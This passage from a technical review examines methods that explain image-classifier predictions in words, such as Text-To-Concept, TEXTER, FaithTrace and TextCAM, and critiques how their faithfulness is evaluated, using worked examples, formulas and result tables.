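A linear map can only rescale and combine the numbers it receives. A more flexible map might fit better, but it could also change the meaning of the features, for example by learning distinctions that the classifier doesn't make. Moayeri and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear map worked. Between many pairs of networks, it predicted more than 60% of the variance in the second network's features. When they passed the first network's features through the map into the second network's final layer, the combination often kept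 much of the second network's accuracy.

The mapped features also usually matched the right words. On a task with 17 classes, transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy when the program chose the class name closest to the mapped features. In another test, Moayeri and colleagues mapped a ResNet-50's final-layer weights for each ImageNet class to CLIP and used a language model to turn each result into one word. Online workers judged the word relevant to the class in 95% of cases.

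The map works better for some concepts than others. Most of the networks did only slightly better than chance at recognising digits. In a test with 28 attributes, the method recognised parts of objects most reliably and colours least. This is a drawback for explaining bird classifiers, since many species differ mainly in colour.

### Cushions for a cat

The more basic objection is that Text-To-Concept never uses the final-layer weights. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, its explanation for a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat" was "cushions". The photograph did contain cushions, and the features evidently encoded them. Cushions could have raised the score for "cat" if the classifier had learned to recognise cats partly by what they lie on, but the similarity would be just as high if the cushions had lowered the score.

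The problem is easier to see when a photograph has several correct labels. Yamauchi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their classifiers to recognise several objects at once. For one photograph, Text-To-Concept explained the label "person" with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". If every label shared one list of phrases, the method would give them all the same explanation, because the mapped features don't depend on the label.

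### TEXTER: six influential neurons

Yamauchi and colleagues instead proposed TEXTER, which first identifies the neurons that contributed most to the class score. It measures their contributions with *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

An ordinary gradient can miss an important input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without the input. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient along a straight path from a neutral *baseline* $x'$ to the actual input:

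$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1. With several inputs, the contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

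TEXTER applies this formula to the entries of the feature vector, with a baseline of all zeros and 100 steps along the path. It keeps the six neurons with the highest contributions. If the final layer is a weighted sum, as in a ResNet-50, the gradient is constant along the path, so each contribution is the activation times the weight, the product that Guo and Farrell used in 2018.

### An image made to excite them

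TEXTER synthesises an image that strongly activates the six unnamed neurons, rather than looking up labels for them. It adjusts the image step by step to increase the sum of their activations. An unrestricted search of this kind usually produces fine-grained noise, which TEXTER avoids by using a technique from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023).

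Fel and colleagues' technique treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). Because people recognise objects mainly by the phases, the technique fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only for the best phases. This prevents the search from adding more fine detail than a typical photograph has.

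The synthetic images tend to repeat the same motif. TEXTER therefore cuts out six patches, each 25% to 30% as wide as the image, and runs them through the classifier and the map to CLIP. It averages each phrase's similarity over the six patches and outputs the phrases with the highest averages. The results were "whisker spots" for the cat and "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression" for the person in the earlier example.

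TEXTER can also explain the score of a class that the classifier did not choose. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier took twig-like fragments in the background for insect limbs. The phrases for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look", which suggests that some evidence for the correct class was also present.

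The photograph affects the synthetic image only through the choice of neurons. TEXTER gives the six chosen neurons equal weight, even if one contributed ten times as much as another, so two photographs with the same top six would produce essentially the same synthetic image. The phrases may therefore describe a typical member of the class more than the particular photograph.

### Why transformers needed a sparse autoencoder

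Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier predicted the same class for each synthetic image as for the original photograph. They tested two versions of TEXTER on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One used the classifier's own neurons, and the other first broke down the feature vector with a sparse autoencoder, which is also used to separate the meanings of neurons that respond to several things. DINO, in the table, is a method for training a network without labels.

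| Classifier | Type | Same class, own neurons | Same class, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | convolutional | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| ViT-S/8, DINO | transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder has eight times as many components as the feature vector has entries, and it sets 90% of them to zero for each image. TEXTER then picks six components instead of six neurons. According to Yamauchi and colleagues, transformers need this step because they build up objects from many parts and mix the features, so no six entries of the feature vector isolate what mattered to the prediction. In convolutional networks, single neurons are often meaningful already, and the autoencoder only adds an approximation error.

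TEXTER's selection rule may also be part of the reason. A ResNet's feature vector has no negative entries because it averages the outputs of the last ReLU, so a neuron can raise the class score only if its weight is positive. A transformer's features can be negative. A neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of −1 adds 2 to the score, so TEXTER might select it. TEXTER would then synthesise an image that raises the activation, which lowers the class score.

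Even a score of 0.92 does not show that the synthetic image contains the same evidence as the photograph. Suppose a classifier recognised a cat by its ears. A synthetic image full of whiskers would still count as a success if the classifier labelled it "cat".

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a further reason for doubt. They added a small circuit to a classifier that made the synthetic images for its neurons show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that networks without such a circuit process synthetic images largely along different paths from natural images. A phrase that fits TEXTER's synthetic image may therefore miss what the classifier detected in the photograph.

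### From a phrase to a direction

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, dropped the synthetic image. Their method, FaithTrace, calculates how the class score would change if a photograph's features moved slightly towards a phrase. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage", while the two earlier methods produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which would suit many birds.

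The idea goes back to Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they collected images of striped things and random other images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". They then measured how fast the "zebra" score rises along this direction (the *directional derivative*). Every new concept needs its own set of example images.

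*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaces the example images with text. It uses a linear map, trained from CLIP to the classifier's feature space, to turn any phrase into a direction in that space. Text-To-Concept maps the other way, from the classifier to CLIP. FaithTrace uses only the map from the classifier to CLIP and obtains the direction by calculus.

Let $a=WF+b$ be the photograph's features after the map, and let $t$ be the phrase's list of numbers from CLIP, scaled to length one. Their cosine similarity is

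$$s=\frac{a\cdot t}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The gradient of $s$ gives the change in $a$ that raises the similarity fastest. By the quotient rule, it is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}=\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\Big(t-s\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\Big)$$

The subtraction removes the part of $t$ that points the same way as $a$, because making $a$ longer would not bring it any closer in angle to the phrase. The chain rule then converts this into a change in the classifier's own features:

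$$v=W^{\top}\frac{\partial s}{\partial a},\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Scaling $v$ to length one ensures that every phrase gets a step of the same size. For a small step $\varepsilon$ in this direction, the class score changes by

$$y^c(F+\varepsilon\hat v)-y^c(F)\approx\varepsilon\,\nabla y^c\cdot\hat v$$

FaithTrace ranks the phrases by the directional derivative $\nabla y^c\cdot\hat v$. If the final layer is a weighted sum, $\nabla y^c$ is the list of weights for the class, and the approximation is exact.

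In the toy classifier, the weights for "cardinal" are (2, −1). Suppose the phrase "snowy branch" gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "red crest" gives (0.8, −0.6). Then:

$$2\times0.6-1\times0.8=0.4,\qquad 2\times0.8+1\times0.6=2.2$$

Both phrases would raise the score, but "red crest" would raise it more than five times as fast. No direction could score higher than the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so "red crest" is close to the best possible phrase.

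The score measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed. A linear final layer has the same gradient for every input, so Nicolson and colleagues can rank phrases for a class without any photograph. In FaithTrace, the photograph still affects the direction $\hat v$, but "red crest" could score highly even for a bird whose crest is out of view. FLEX has the same weakness.

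The directions that $W^{\top}$ can produce are also limited. The version of CLIP that FaithTrace uses describes an image with 512 numbers, whereas a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so these directions all lie in a part of the feature space with at most 512 dimensions. If the classifier relies on a direction outside that part, no phrase can produce it.

### Results for a ResNet-50

Yamauchi and colleagues computed the directional derivative for each method's top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All methods chose from the same concept banks.

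| Method | Mean score | Share of negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the bank | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

FaithTrace was bound to come first because it picks the phrase with the highest score on this measure. Comparing the other two methods is more informative, since neither uses the measure to choose phrases. TEXTER's mean is about twice as high as Text-To-Concept's, which suggests that picking out influential neurons helps. But on the transformer trained with DINO, TEXTER's mean was lower, at −0.008 compared with 0.003 for Text-To-Concept.

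Most of the random phrases lowered the predicted class's score, even though language models had written them to suit that class. A likely reason is that the formula subtracts part of the photograph's own vector, which lowers the class score if the photograph is already a very good example of its class. The results for misclassified photographs fit this explanation. These photographs are probably worse examples of the predicted class, and random phrases had negative scores for only 65% of them. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier treats the feature as evidence against the class.

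For FaithTrace, a negative score means that no phrase in the bank had a positive score. This happened for 3.6% of the photographs, and Yamauchi and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the bank.

They also tested larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the length of the feature vector, and measured the classifier's confidence, calculated from the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival. The lead is useful to measure because a phrase like "feathers" might raise the scores of all birds equally, without helping the classifier tell them apart. Moving towards FaithTrace's top phrase raised the ResNet-50's confidence by a total of 0.037 over six step sizes, with confidence measured on a scale from 0 to 1 at each step. The total was 0.012 for TEXTER and almost zero for Text-To-Concept. Moving away from the top phrase lowered confidence by 0.055 for FaithTrace, 0.026 for TEXTER and 0.010 for Text-To-Concept.

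FaithTrace's phrases had the largest effect here too, but the effect was small, averaging less than one percentage point per step. This may be partly because the classifier was already close to full confidence on many photographs. For 100 misclassified photographs, the total increase with FaithTrace was 0.159.

### A jay mistaken for a heron

Explanations are also most useful when a photograph is misclassified. In one case, a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept explained this with "bird in motion" and TEXTER with "foraging behavior", which both scored slightly below zero. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", which scored 0.059. Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background misled the classifier.

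This is a good hypothesis, and it is much more useful to a developer than "bird in motion". But the phrase's score only shows that more wetland-like features would raise the classifier's score for "little blue heron". If the classifier associates herons with wetlands, that is probably true of many photographs, including some with no water. To find out whether the background caused this mistake, the researchers would have to replace it and see whether the prediction changed. They don't report such a test.

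Nicolson and colleagues provide stronger evidence that directional derivatives can reveal a bias, because they introduced the bias themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise five categories of chest X-ray, including atelectasis (a collapsed lung). They removed every patient with atelectasis from the training data unless the patient had a medical device such as a tube or a pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their directional derivative for "atelectasis". Such devices were mentioned in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The share of sentences related to atelectasis itself fell from 56% to 4%.

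These rankings describe the class as a whole, so they don't show that the method would find the cause of a single wrong prediction. The normal classifier's 13 sentences about devices are also hard to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues name three possible sources of such unexpected phrases: the classifier may use the feature, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy. They could not tell which was responsible.

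### What goes into the concept bank

TEXTER and FaithTrace build a new concept bank of 130 phrases for every prediction. GPT-3.5, a language model, writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class alone. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. Each model produces about ten phrases at a time and receives the list so far to avoid repeats. The phrases have one to three words and must not name the class. The program removes any duplicates.

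The instructions call for features of the object, such as its shape and colour, and for its surroundings. This is an advantage over the CUB captions, whose writers had to leave out the background. FaithTrace could explain one prediction of "goldfish" with "glass aquarium" only because the bank contained that phrase.

The instructions also call for visual features, but the models don't always give them. Text-To-Concept's top phrase for a bullfrog was "distinctive ribbit sound", which a photograph can't show. The phrase presumably ranked first because CLIP associates it with frogs.

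The models write nearly all the phrases to fit the predicted class, so almost any choice from the bank will sound reasonable, even the random baseline's. A reader therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether the method has found what the classifier used.

A feature that is missing from the bank can't appear in the explanation, however much the classifier relies on it. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, and one widely used VGG-16 relies on them to predict "carton", according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). *Mark My Words* (2023) found that all the networks it studied were sensitive to such watermarks, and that many other classes were affected. GPT-3.5 would probably not include watermarks in a list of features that distinguish cartons. Qwen2.5-VL receives the photograph, but it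 is asked for features that help to identify a carton, so it might also leave out the watermark.

In that case, the methods would still return the best of the remaining phrases, perhaps "cardboard texture". Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that uniformly low similarities or an unstable ranking may be signs of an incomplete bank. But if "cardboard texture" also raises the class score, the result would not show that a more important feature is missing.

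Someone who suspects a particular feature can add a phrase for it to the bank, since a new phrase needs no images or further training. Nicolson and colleagues used their method interactively in this way in a competition to find faults the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers, and identified all four secret faults. For watermarks, even the right phrase might not be enough, because the map to CLIP would have to preserve information about written characters, and Text-To-Concept's poor results with digits suggest that it may not.

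## Tests of whether the words match what the network used

Researchers have tested these methods in at least six ways. Some tests show only that a sentence reads like a human caption, while others change the classifier or its input and record what happens to the prediction. An unfaithful explanation can pass any of them:

| Test | What a good score establishes | An unfaithful explanation that would pass |
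|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human captions (BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr) | People describe such images in similar words | "A black and white bird with a red eye", for a grebe that the classifier recognised by the water |
| Similarity of text and image (CLIP-Score) | The text fits the photograph | "Cushions", for a cat on cushions that lowered the score for "cat" |
| Agreement with a heatmap (DREL) | The text names an object that the heatmap marks | "A white throat", when the classifier responded to the throat's black feathers |
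| Covering image regions | The region affects the prediction | "Scaly texture", when the classifier relied on the shape of the snake's body |
| Switching off neurons | Those neurons affect the prediction | "Volcanoes", as a wrong label for a neuron that responds to water |
| Moving the feature vector | More of the feature would raise the class score | "A red crest", for a cardinal whose crest is out of view |

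The first two tests don't involve the classifier. If one classifier recognised grebes by their eyes and another by the water, the same sentence would get the same score for both. Wickramanayake and colleagues designed DREL because caption measures have this limitation. Sammani and Deligiannis use CLIP-Score instead of caption measures because a sentence produced without training examples will rarely share word sequences with one written by a person. Yamauchi and colleagues concede in the TEXTER paper that a plausible description "may not reflect the evidence actually used by the model".

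The last three tests are stronger because they intervene, but in each the intervention doesn't exactly match the words. Covering a region hides many features at once. Yamauchi and colleagues point out in the FaithTrace paper that people cover nearly the same pixels for "snake body" as for "scaly texture". A feature that is a relationship between two things may have no region to cover.

Covering parts of an image with white rectangles can also change which features the classifier uses. When Wojciechowski and colleagues ran their pipeline again on the partly covered images, an average of 78% of the neurons it selected were different. A changed prediction may therefore mean that the classifier lost the evidence it had relied on, or that it responded to the rectangles.

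### Scores that resemble the method

A more general problem is that researchers often score a method by something its own procedure already uses. FLEX weights features by their gradients, and DREL compares the words with a heatmap made from gradients. The 2025 zero-shot method picks its final sentence by CLIP-Score and is then scored by CLIP-Score. TEXTER picks phrases that fit its synthetic images, and its main test measures how well they fit. FaithTrace is scored by the directional derivative it maximises. In the neuron-masking test of the 2024 pipeline, readers chose from the labels GPT-4 had used to write the explanations.

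A high score in such a test mostly shows that the procedure worked as designed, and the design could still be wrong. For example, if Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong body part, FLEX might name that part and would then score well on DREL.

Sammani and Deligiannis chose CLIP-Score for the final selection because it plays no part in generating the sentences, which depends on similarity to the classifier's features. That is a good reason to select by CLIP-Score, but not to report it as a result, because picking the highest-scoring of 20 sentences raises the reported score. If the scores of 20 independent sentences had a standard deviation of one point, the best would on average be 1.9 points above their mean, which is close to the method's lead of about two points over its rivals. The 20 sentences aren't independent, so the real benefit may be smaller, but a fair comparison would select the best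 of 20 sentences from each rival method too.

The zero-shot method has no clear lead on cosine similarity, the measure that does involve the classifier's features. For DINOv2-B, a transformer, it scored 0.314, compared with 0.354 to 0.362 for the supervised models. Sammani and Deligiannis call the measure suboptimal because it treats the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) as identical. But doubling a feature vector also doubles every class's weighted sum, which usually leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it isn't obvious that a measure of faithfulness should distinguish the two. The zero-shot method also uses cosine similarity to choose its words.

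Yamauchi and colleagues argue for comparing text with synthetic images because a comparison with the original photograph favors text that describes the photograph over text that names the features the network used. They argue that the synthetic images isolate the features behind the prediction, since convolutional classifiers usually assign them to the same class as the photograph. They also report the comparison with the original photographs, in which Text-To-Concept outperforms TEXTER on all four measures for all five classifiers.

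Yamauchi and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the direction it describes strongly affects the class score, and FaithTrace's measure is the right one by that definition. But the measure does not establish what the classifier found in a particular photograph, as the example of the cardinal with the hidden crest shows.

### When the tests disagree

It is more informative to compare methods on a measure that neither of them optimises. FaithTrace's measure can serve this purpose for Text-To-Concept and TEXTER. TEXTER scores higher on four of the five classifiers but lower on the fifth, a transformer trained with DINO. Yamauchi and colleagues' two papers contain four kinds of test for this transformer, and higher is better in every row:

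| Measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score with TEXTER's synthetic images | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| CLIP-Score with the photographs | 0.308 | 0.318 | 0.310 |
| Class score as the named regions appear | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Directional derivative | −0.027 | 0.003 | −0.008 |

Each method wins two of the four. For the third row, CLIPSeg, a model that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, marked the regions, and the program added them to a blank image step by step. TEXTER led on all five classifiers. This is probably the best evidence for it, because the test uses neither TEXTER's synthetic images nor its choice of neurons.

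But the margins were sometimes small. For the ResNet-50, the score was 0.490 for TEXTER, 0.481 for Text-To-Concept and 0.482 for random phrases. When the program instead deleted the regions from the photograph, random phrases again did slightly better than Text-To-Concept. Either Text-To-Concept's phrases are no better than random ones here, or the test barely separates good phrases from bad ones. Yamauchi and colleagues warn that phrases with overlapping regions may make the test insensitive.

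### Why random phrases lower the class score

In FaithTrace's test, a random phrase from the concept bank lowered the score of the predicted class for 62% to 86% of photographs, depending on the classifier. This may be because people associate the phrases with the class but the classifier doesn't use them, or because of the subtraction in the formula for the direction.

Suppose the final layer is a weighted sum. Let $u$ be the class's weight vector after the map to CLIP's space, $a$ the photograph's mapped features and $t$ the phrase, all scaled to length one. The directional derivative then has the same sign as

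$$u\cdot t-(a\cdot t)(a\cdot u)$$

If the photograph is a good example of its class, $a\cdot u$ might be 0.8. A phrase with a similarity of 0.25 to the photograph would then get a positive score only if its similarity to the class were more than 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If its similarity to the class were 0.15, its score would be negative even though that similarity is positive.

The random phrases are therefore a better baseline than zero, which is not a neutral point on this scale. By that standard, TEXTER's −0.008 on the DINO transformer is better than chance. The researchers could have tested which explanation is correct by adding random phrases written for other classes. If those scores were also mostly negative and of similar size, the formula would be the likely cause.

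The tests with larger steps need the same correction. Moving the features either towards or away from a single random phrase lowered every classifier's average confidence, because confidence depends on the lead over the strongest rival class and a step in almost any direction brings some rival closer. For the ResNet-18, moving away from a phrase lowered confidence by a total of 0.045 for random phrases, 0.051 for Text-To-Concept, 0.102 for TEXTER and 0.210 for FaithTrace. Nearly all of Text-To-Concept's effect could therefore come from moving the features in any direction, while the effects of TEXTER and FaithTrace clearly exceed the random baseline.

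### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

DREL assumes that Grad-CAM marks what the classifier used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimum requirement for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what those layers had learned.

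Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp outlines, failed because its pictures hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to bring out the tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears, so those details may have come more from the photograph's edges than from anything the network had learned about cats.

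Later researchers disputed how much the check can show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures may result from the chosen tasks rather than the heatmap methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, argued that uninformative maps can easily get high scores because the check rewards change. They also argued that a correct heatmap shouldn't change completely, because feature maps with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random.

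Passing the check therefore rules out one serious fault in Grad-CAM. But DREL needs the brightest point to mark the body part that mattered most, and the check doesn't establish that it does.

### Testing neuron labels with generated pictures

Tests of neuron labels have an advantage over tests of whole explanations because the correct label is known for neurons in the final layer. *CoSy*, which uses these known labels, compares a neuron's activations on generated pictures of a label with those on ordinary photographs. Its two scores are the AUC, also used in the LINE study, and the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

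The researchers first tried the procedure on 50 final-layer neurons. Across four networks, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct class names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. Generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges mostly overlapped.

For 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. *CoSy* warns that INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect scored higher on MAD, which INVERT doesn't optimise, with 4.98 compared with 4.62 for INVERT. Even though it chooses labels by AUC, INVERT reached an AUC of only 0.73 on a DINO transformer, compared with 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect.

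MILAN, which supplied the words for the 2024 pipeline, had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.65 on all six networks in the comparison. Wojciechowski and colleagues argue that label generation doesn't make the explanations less faithful "as long as its output is of sufficient quality". Even if the scores underrate abstract labels, they give little reason to think that MILAN's labels are good enough.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

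Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks for the measures used to score explanations. The Missing Labels Test removes correct labels from a concept, and the Extra Labels Test adds false ones. A measure should give a lower score in both cases. *CoSy*'s two scores, AUC and MAD, each fail at least one of these tests, as do ratings of the most activating images.

To see why, suppose a neuron is equally active for all dogs and inactive otherwise. A set of 1,000 photographs includes 100 of dogs, ten of them poodles, and 200 of other animals. The generated pictures of animals contain the same share of dogs, and ties count as half.

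| Label | Share of activating images that fit | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| poodle | 10% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| animal | 100% | 0.62 | 0.51 |

People who rate only the activating images can't tell "dog" from "animal". AUC can't tell "dog" from "poodle", because every poodle activates the neuron. Only the correlation gives the correct label the highest score. It compares the neuron's activation $a_x$ for each image with $c_x$, which is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't:

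$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{(a_x-\mu_a)(c_x-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations.

### The crowdsourced study

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used this measure in a study with online workers, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). The obstacle was the cost of checking a label against all 50,000 images in a standard test set, about $600 per label. Workers' judgements were also wrong about 23% of the time.

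The researchers reduced the number of images by choosing those most likely to affect the correlation. To choose them, they used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate where each label would apply. To correct for the uneven selection, they weighted each judgement by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ at random and $q(x)$ is the probability of drawing it under the new scheme.

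To deal with errors, they used Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose a label fits 5% of images and workers have an error rate of 23%. If two of three workers say the label fits an image, the probability that it does is only 15%. If all three say so, the probability is 66%. A majority vote would accept the label in both cases.

*Beyond Top Activations* tested labels from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer. For each neuron, workers judged the labels on 180 images, with three workers per image. Judging all 1,000 pairs of neuron and label cost $2,160. The best method was Linear Explanations, which, unlike the others, is designed to match the whole range of a neuron's activations. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but was limited to one concept here. Two recent methods based on large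 language models did no better than simpler ones, which the paper attributes partly to labels that were too specific.

Even the best correlations were only about 0.2, so a label accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. Workers' errors probably lowered the correlations, and a yes-or-no label can't match graded activations perfectly. Still, correlations this low suggest that a neuron's label is not a full account of what it detects.

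This study isn't entirely independent of the methods either. The version of Linear Explanations that won learns from SigLIP's outputs, and SigLIP was also used to help select the images and to set the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule. Two of the researchers had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, also gives results without SigLIP's starting probabilities. For the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations still had the highest correlation, at 0.178 (standard error 0.011), followed by the runner-up at 0.158 (standard error 0.013). This lead could therefore be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain the low correlations for all the methods.

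Oikarinen and colleagues also note that their test covers only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the output.

### Networks with a planted cue

Researchers can test an explanation method on a network they have trained to rely on a known cue. They add the cue to the training images of one class, then remove or change it in new images to confirm that the network uses it. The explanation method should then name the cue. This test doesn't depend on a heatmap being correct, as DREL does, or on what people find convincing, as ratings do.

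Two experiments described in earlier sections test whether the words match what the network used. Hernandez and colleagues used class names written on the images, and Nicolson and colleagues used medical devices in chest X-rays. The normal classifier in the X-ray experiment is important evidence because it shows how often devices came up without the planted cue.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues ran a similar test of heatmaps in their 2017 paper. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them and varied how often the captions were wrong, so that some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. People who saw saliency maps for these networks correctly identified whether the caption or the object was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions were plainly visible, so the difficulty was in judging importance from a heatmap.

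These tests may still be too easy, because the researchers know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and other explanation methods for cases where the user doesn't know the cue. The methods did poorly, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

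Yamauchi and colleagues don't report a planted-cue test for TEXTER or FaithTrace. A convincing test would use two classifiers, one trained with the cue and one without it, that give the same label to the same photograph. Only the first classifier's explanation should mention the cue. The language models that write the concept bank should receive no hint about the cue, because a user looking for a real fault couldn't provide one.

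## Language data required, and the alternatives: captioners, concept bottlenecks and vision-language models

A classifier's feature maps contain no words, so a method that explains them has to get its words from somewhere else. Some methods rely on captions of the classifier's own images, while others leave the connection between images and words to a pretrained model:

| Method | Language data | Pretrained models that help supply the words |
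|---|---|---|
| The 2016 model of Hendricks and colleagues, Guo and Farrell's method, FLEX | Several captions for each of the classifier's images | – |
| Network Dissection | Named outlines in a separate image collection | – |
| MILAN | About 60,000 human descriptions of neurons | – |
| The 2024 pipeline | MILAN's descriptions | GPT-4 |
| DeViL | About three million web captions | OPT-125M |
| The 2025 zero-shot method | Names of the classifier's 1,000 classes | MPNet, GPT-2, CLIP |
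| CLIP-Dissect | A list of common words | CLIP |
| Text-To-Concept, TEXTER, FaithTrace | A concept bank | CLIP, and the language models that write the bank |

CUB has roughly 59,000 or 118,000 sentences, depending on whether the correct number per image is five or ten. MILAN's descriptions are similar in number and cost about $4,800 at eight cents each, but researchers can reuse them more often. Using FLEX on a moth classifier would require thousands of new captions. MILAN could label the same classifier without any new text, though its descriptions would probably be worse for images unlike those in its training data.

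### What captions need to contain

Captions help only if they name parts and properties. "A bird on a branch" is almost useless to a method that has to tell 200 species apart, whereas "a red crest and a thick orange beak" names two parts and three properties.

Several people also need to describe each image, because one person will leave out much of what is visible. Suppose 100 images show a red crest, a feature map is important in exactly those images, and each writer mentions the crest with a probability of 0.3. With one caption per image, "crest" appears in the captions of about 30 images, so its Dice score in FLEX is 2 × 30 / (30 + 100) = 0.46. A vague word such as "small" would score higher, at 0.55, if it appeared in the captions of 60 of the 100 images and 60 others. With five independent captions per image, "crest" would appear for about 83 of the images and score 0.91.

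More captions cannot separate features that always appear together, so the images also need enough variety.

### What captions cannot supply

The calculation also assumes that each writer has some chance of mentioning the feature. If writers never mention the lake, a watermark or background blur, collecting more captions will not provide a word for it.

A more basic limitation is that the people who write captions don't know what the classifier used. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) rendered pictures of red and blue cubes and balls, and trained two classifiers on the same frozen image features, one to sort the objects by shape and the other by colour. For a blue cube, the two Grad-CAM heatmaps are nearly identical, since both classifiers depend on the object. The caption "a blue cube" describes the picture correctly, but it doesn't show which classifier relied on the colour and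 which on the shape.

TextCAM does distinguish them. For each feature map $k$, it takes the images with the highest and lowest average activations and finds the direction $p_k$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. It then adds up these directions:

$$T=\sum_k\alpha^c_k\,F_k\,p_k$$

Here $\alpha^c_k$ is the map's Grad-CAM weight and $F_k$ is its average activation in the current image. A map that is all zeros adds nothing to $T$, which avoids FLEX's problem of selecting a map for a crest that is out of view. Finally, the program looks for a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to approximately $T$, with a penalty for near-synonyms.

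For all 100 test pictures per classifier, TextCAM's top word named the shape for the shape classifier and the colour for the colour classifier. The concept bank had only six words, which made the choice easier. But a captioner could not pass this test, because it would receive the same picture for both classifiers.

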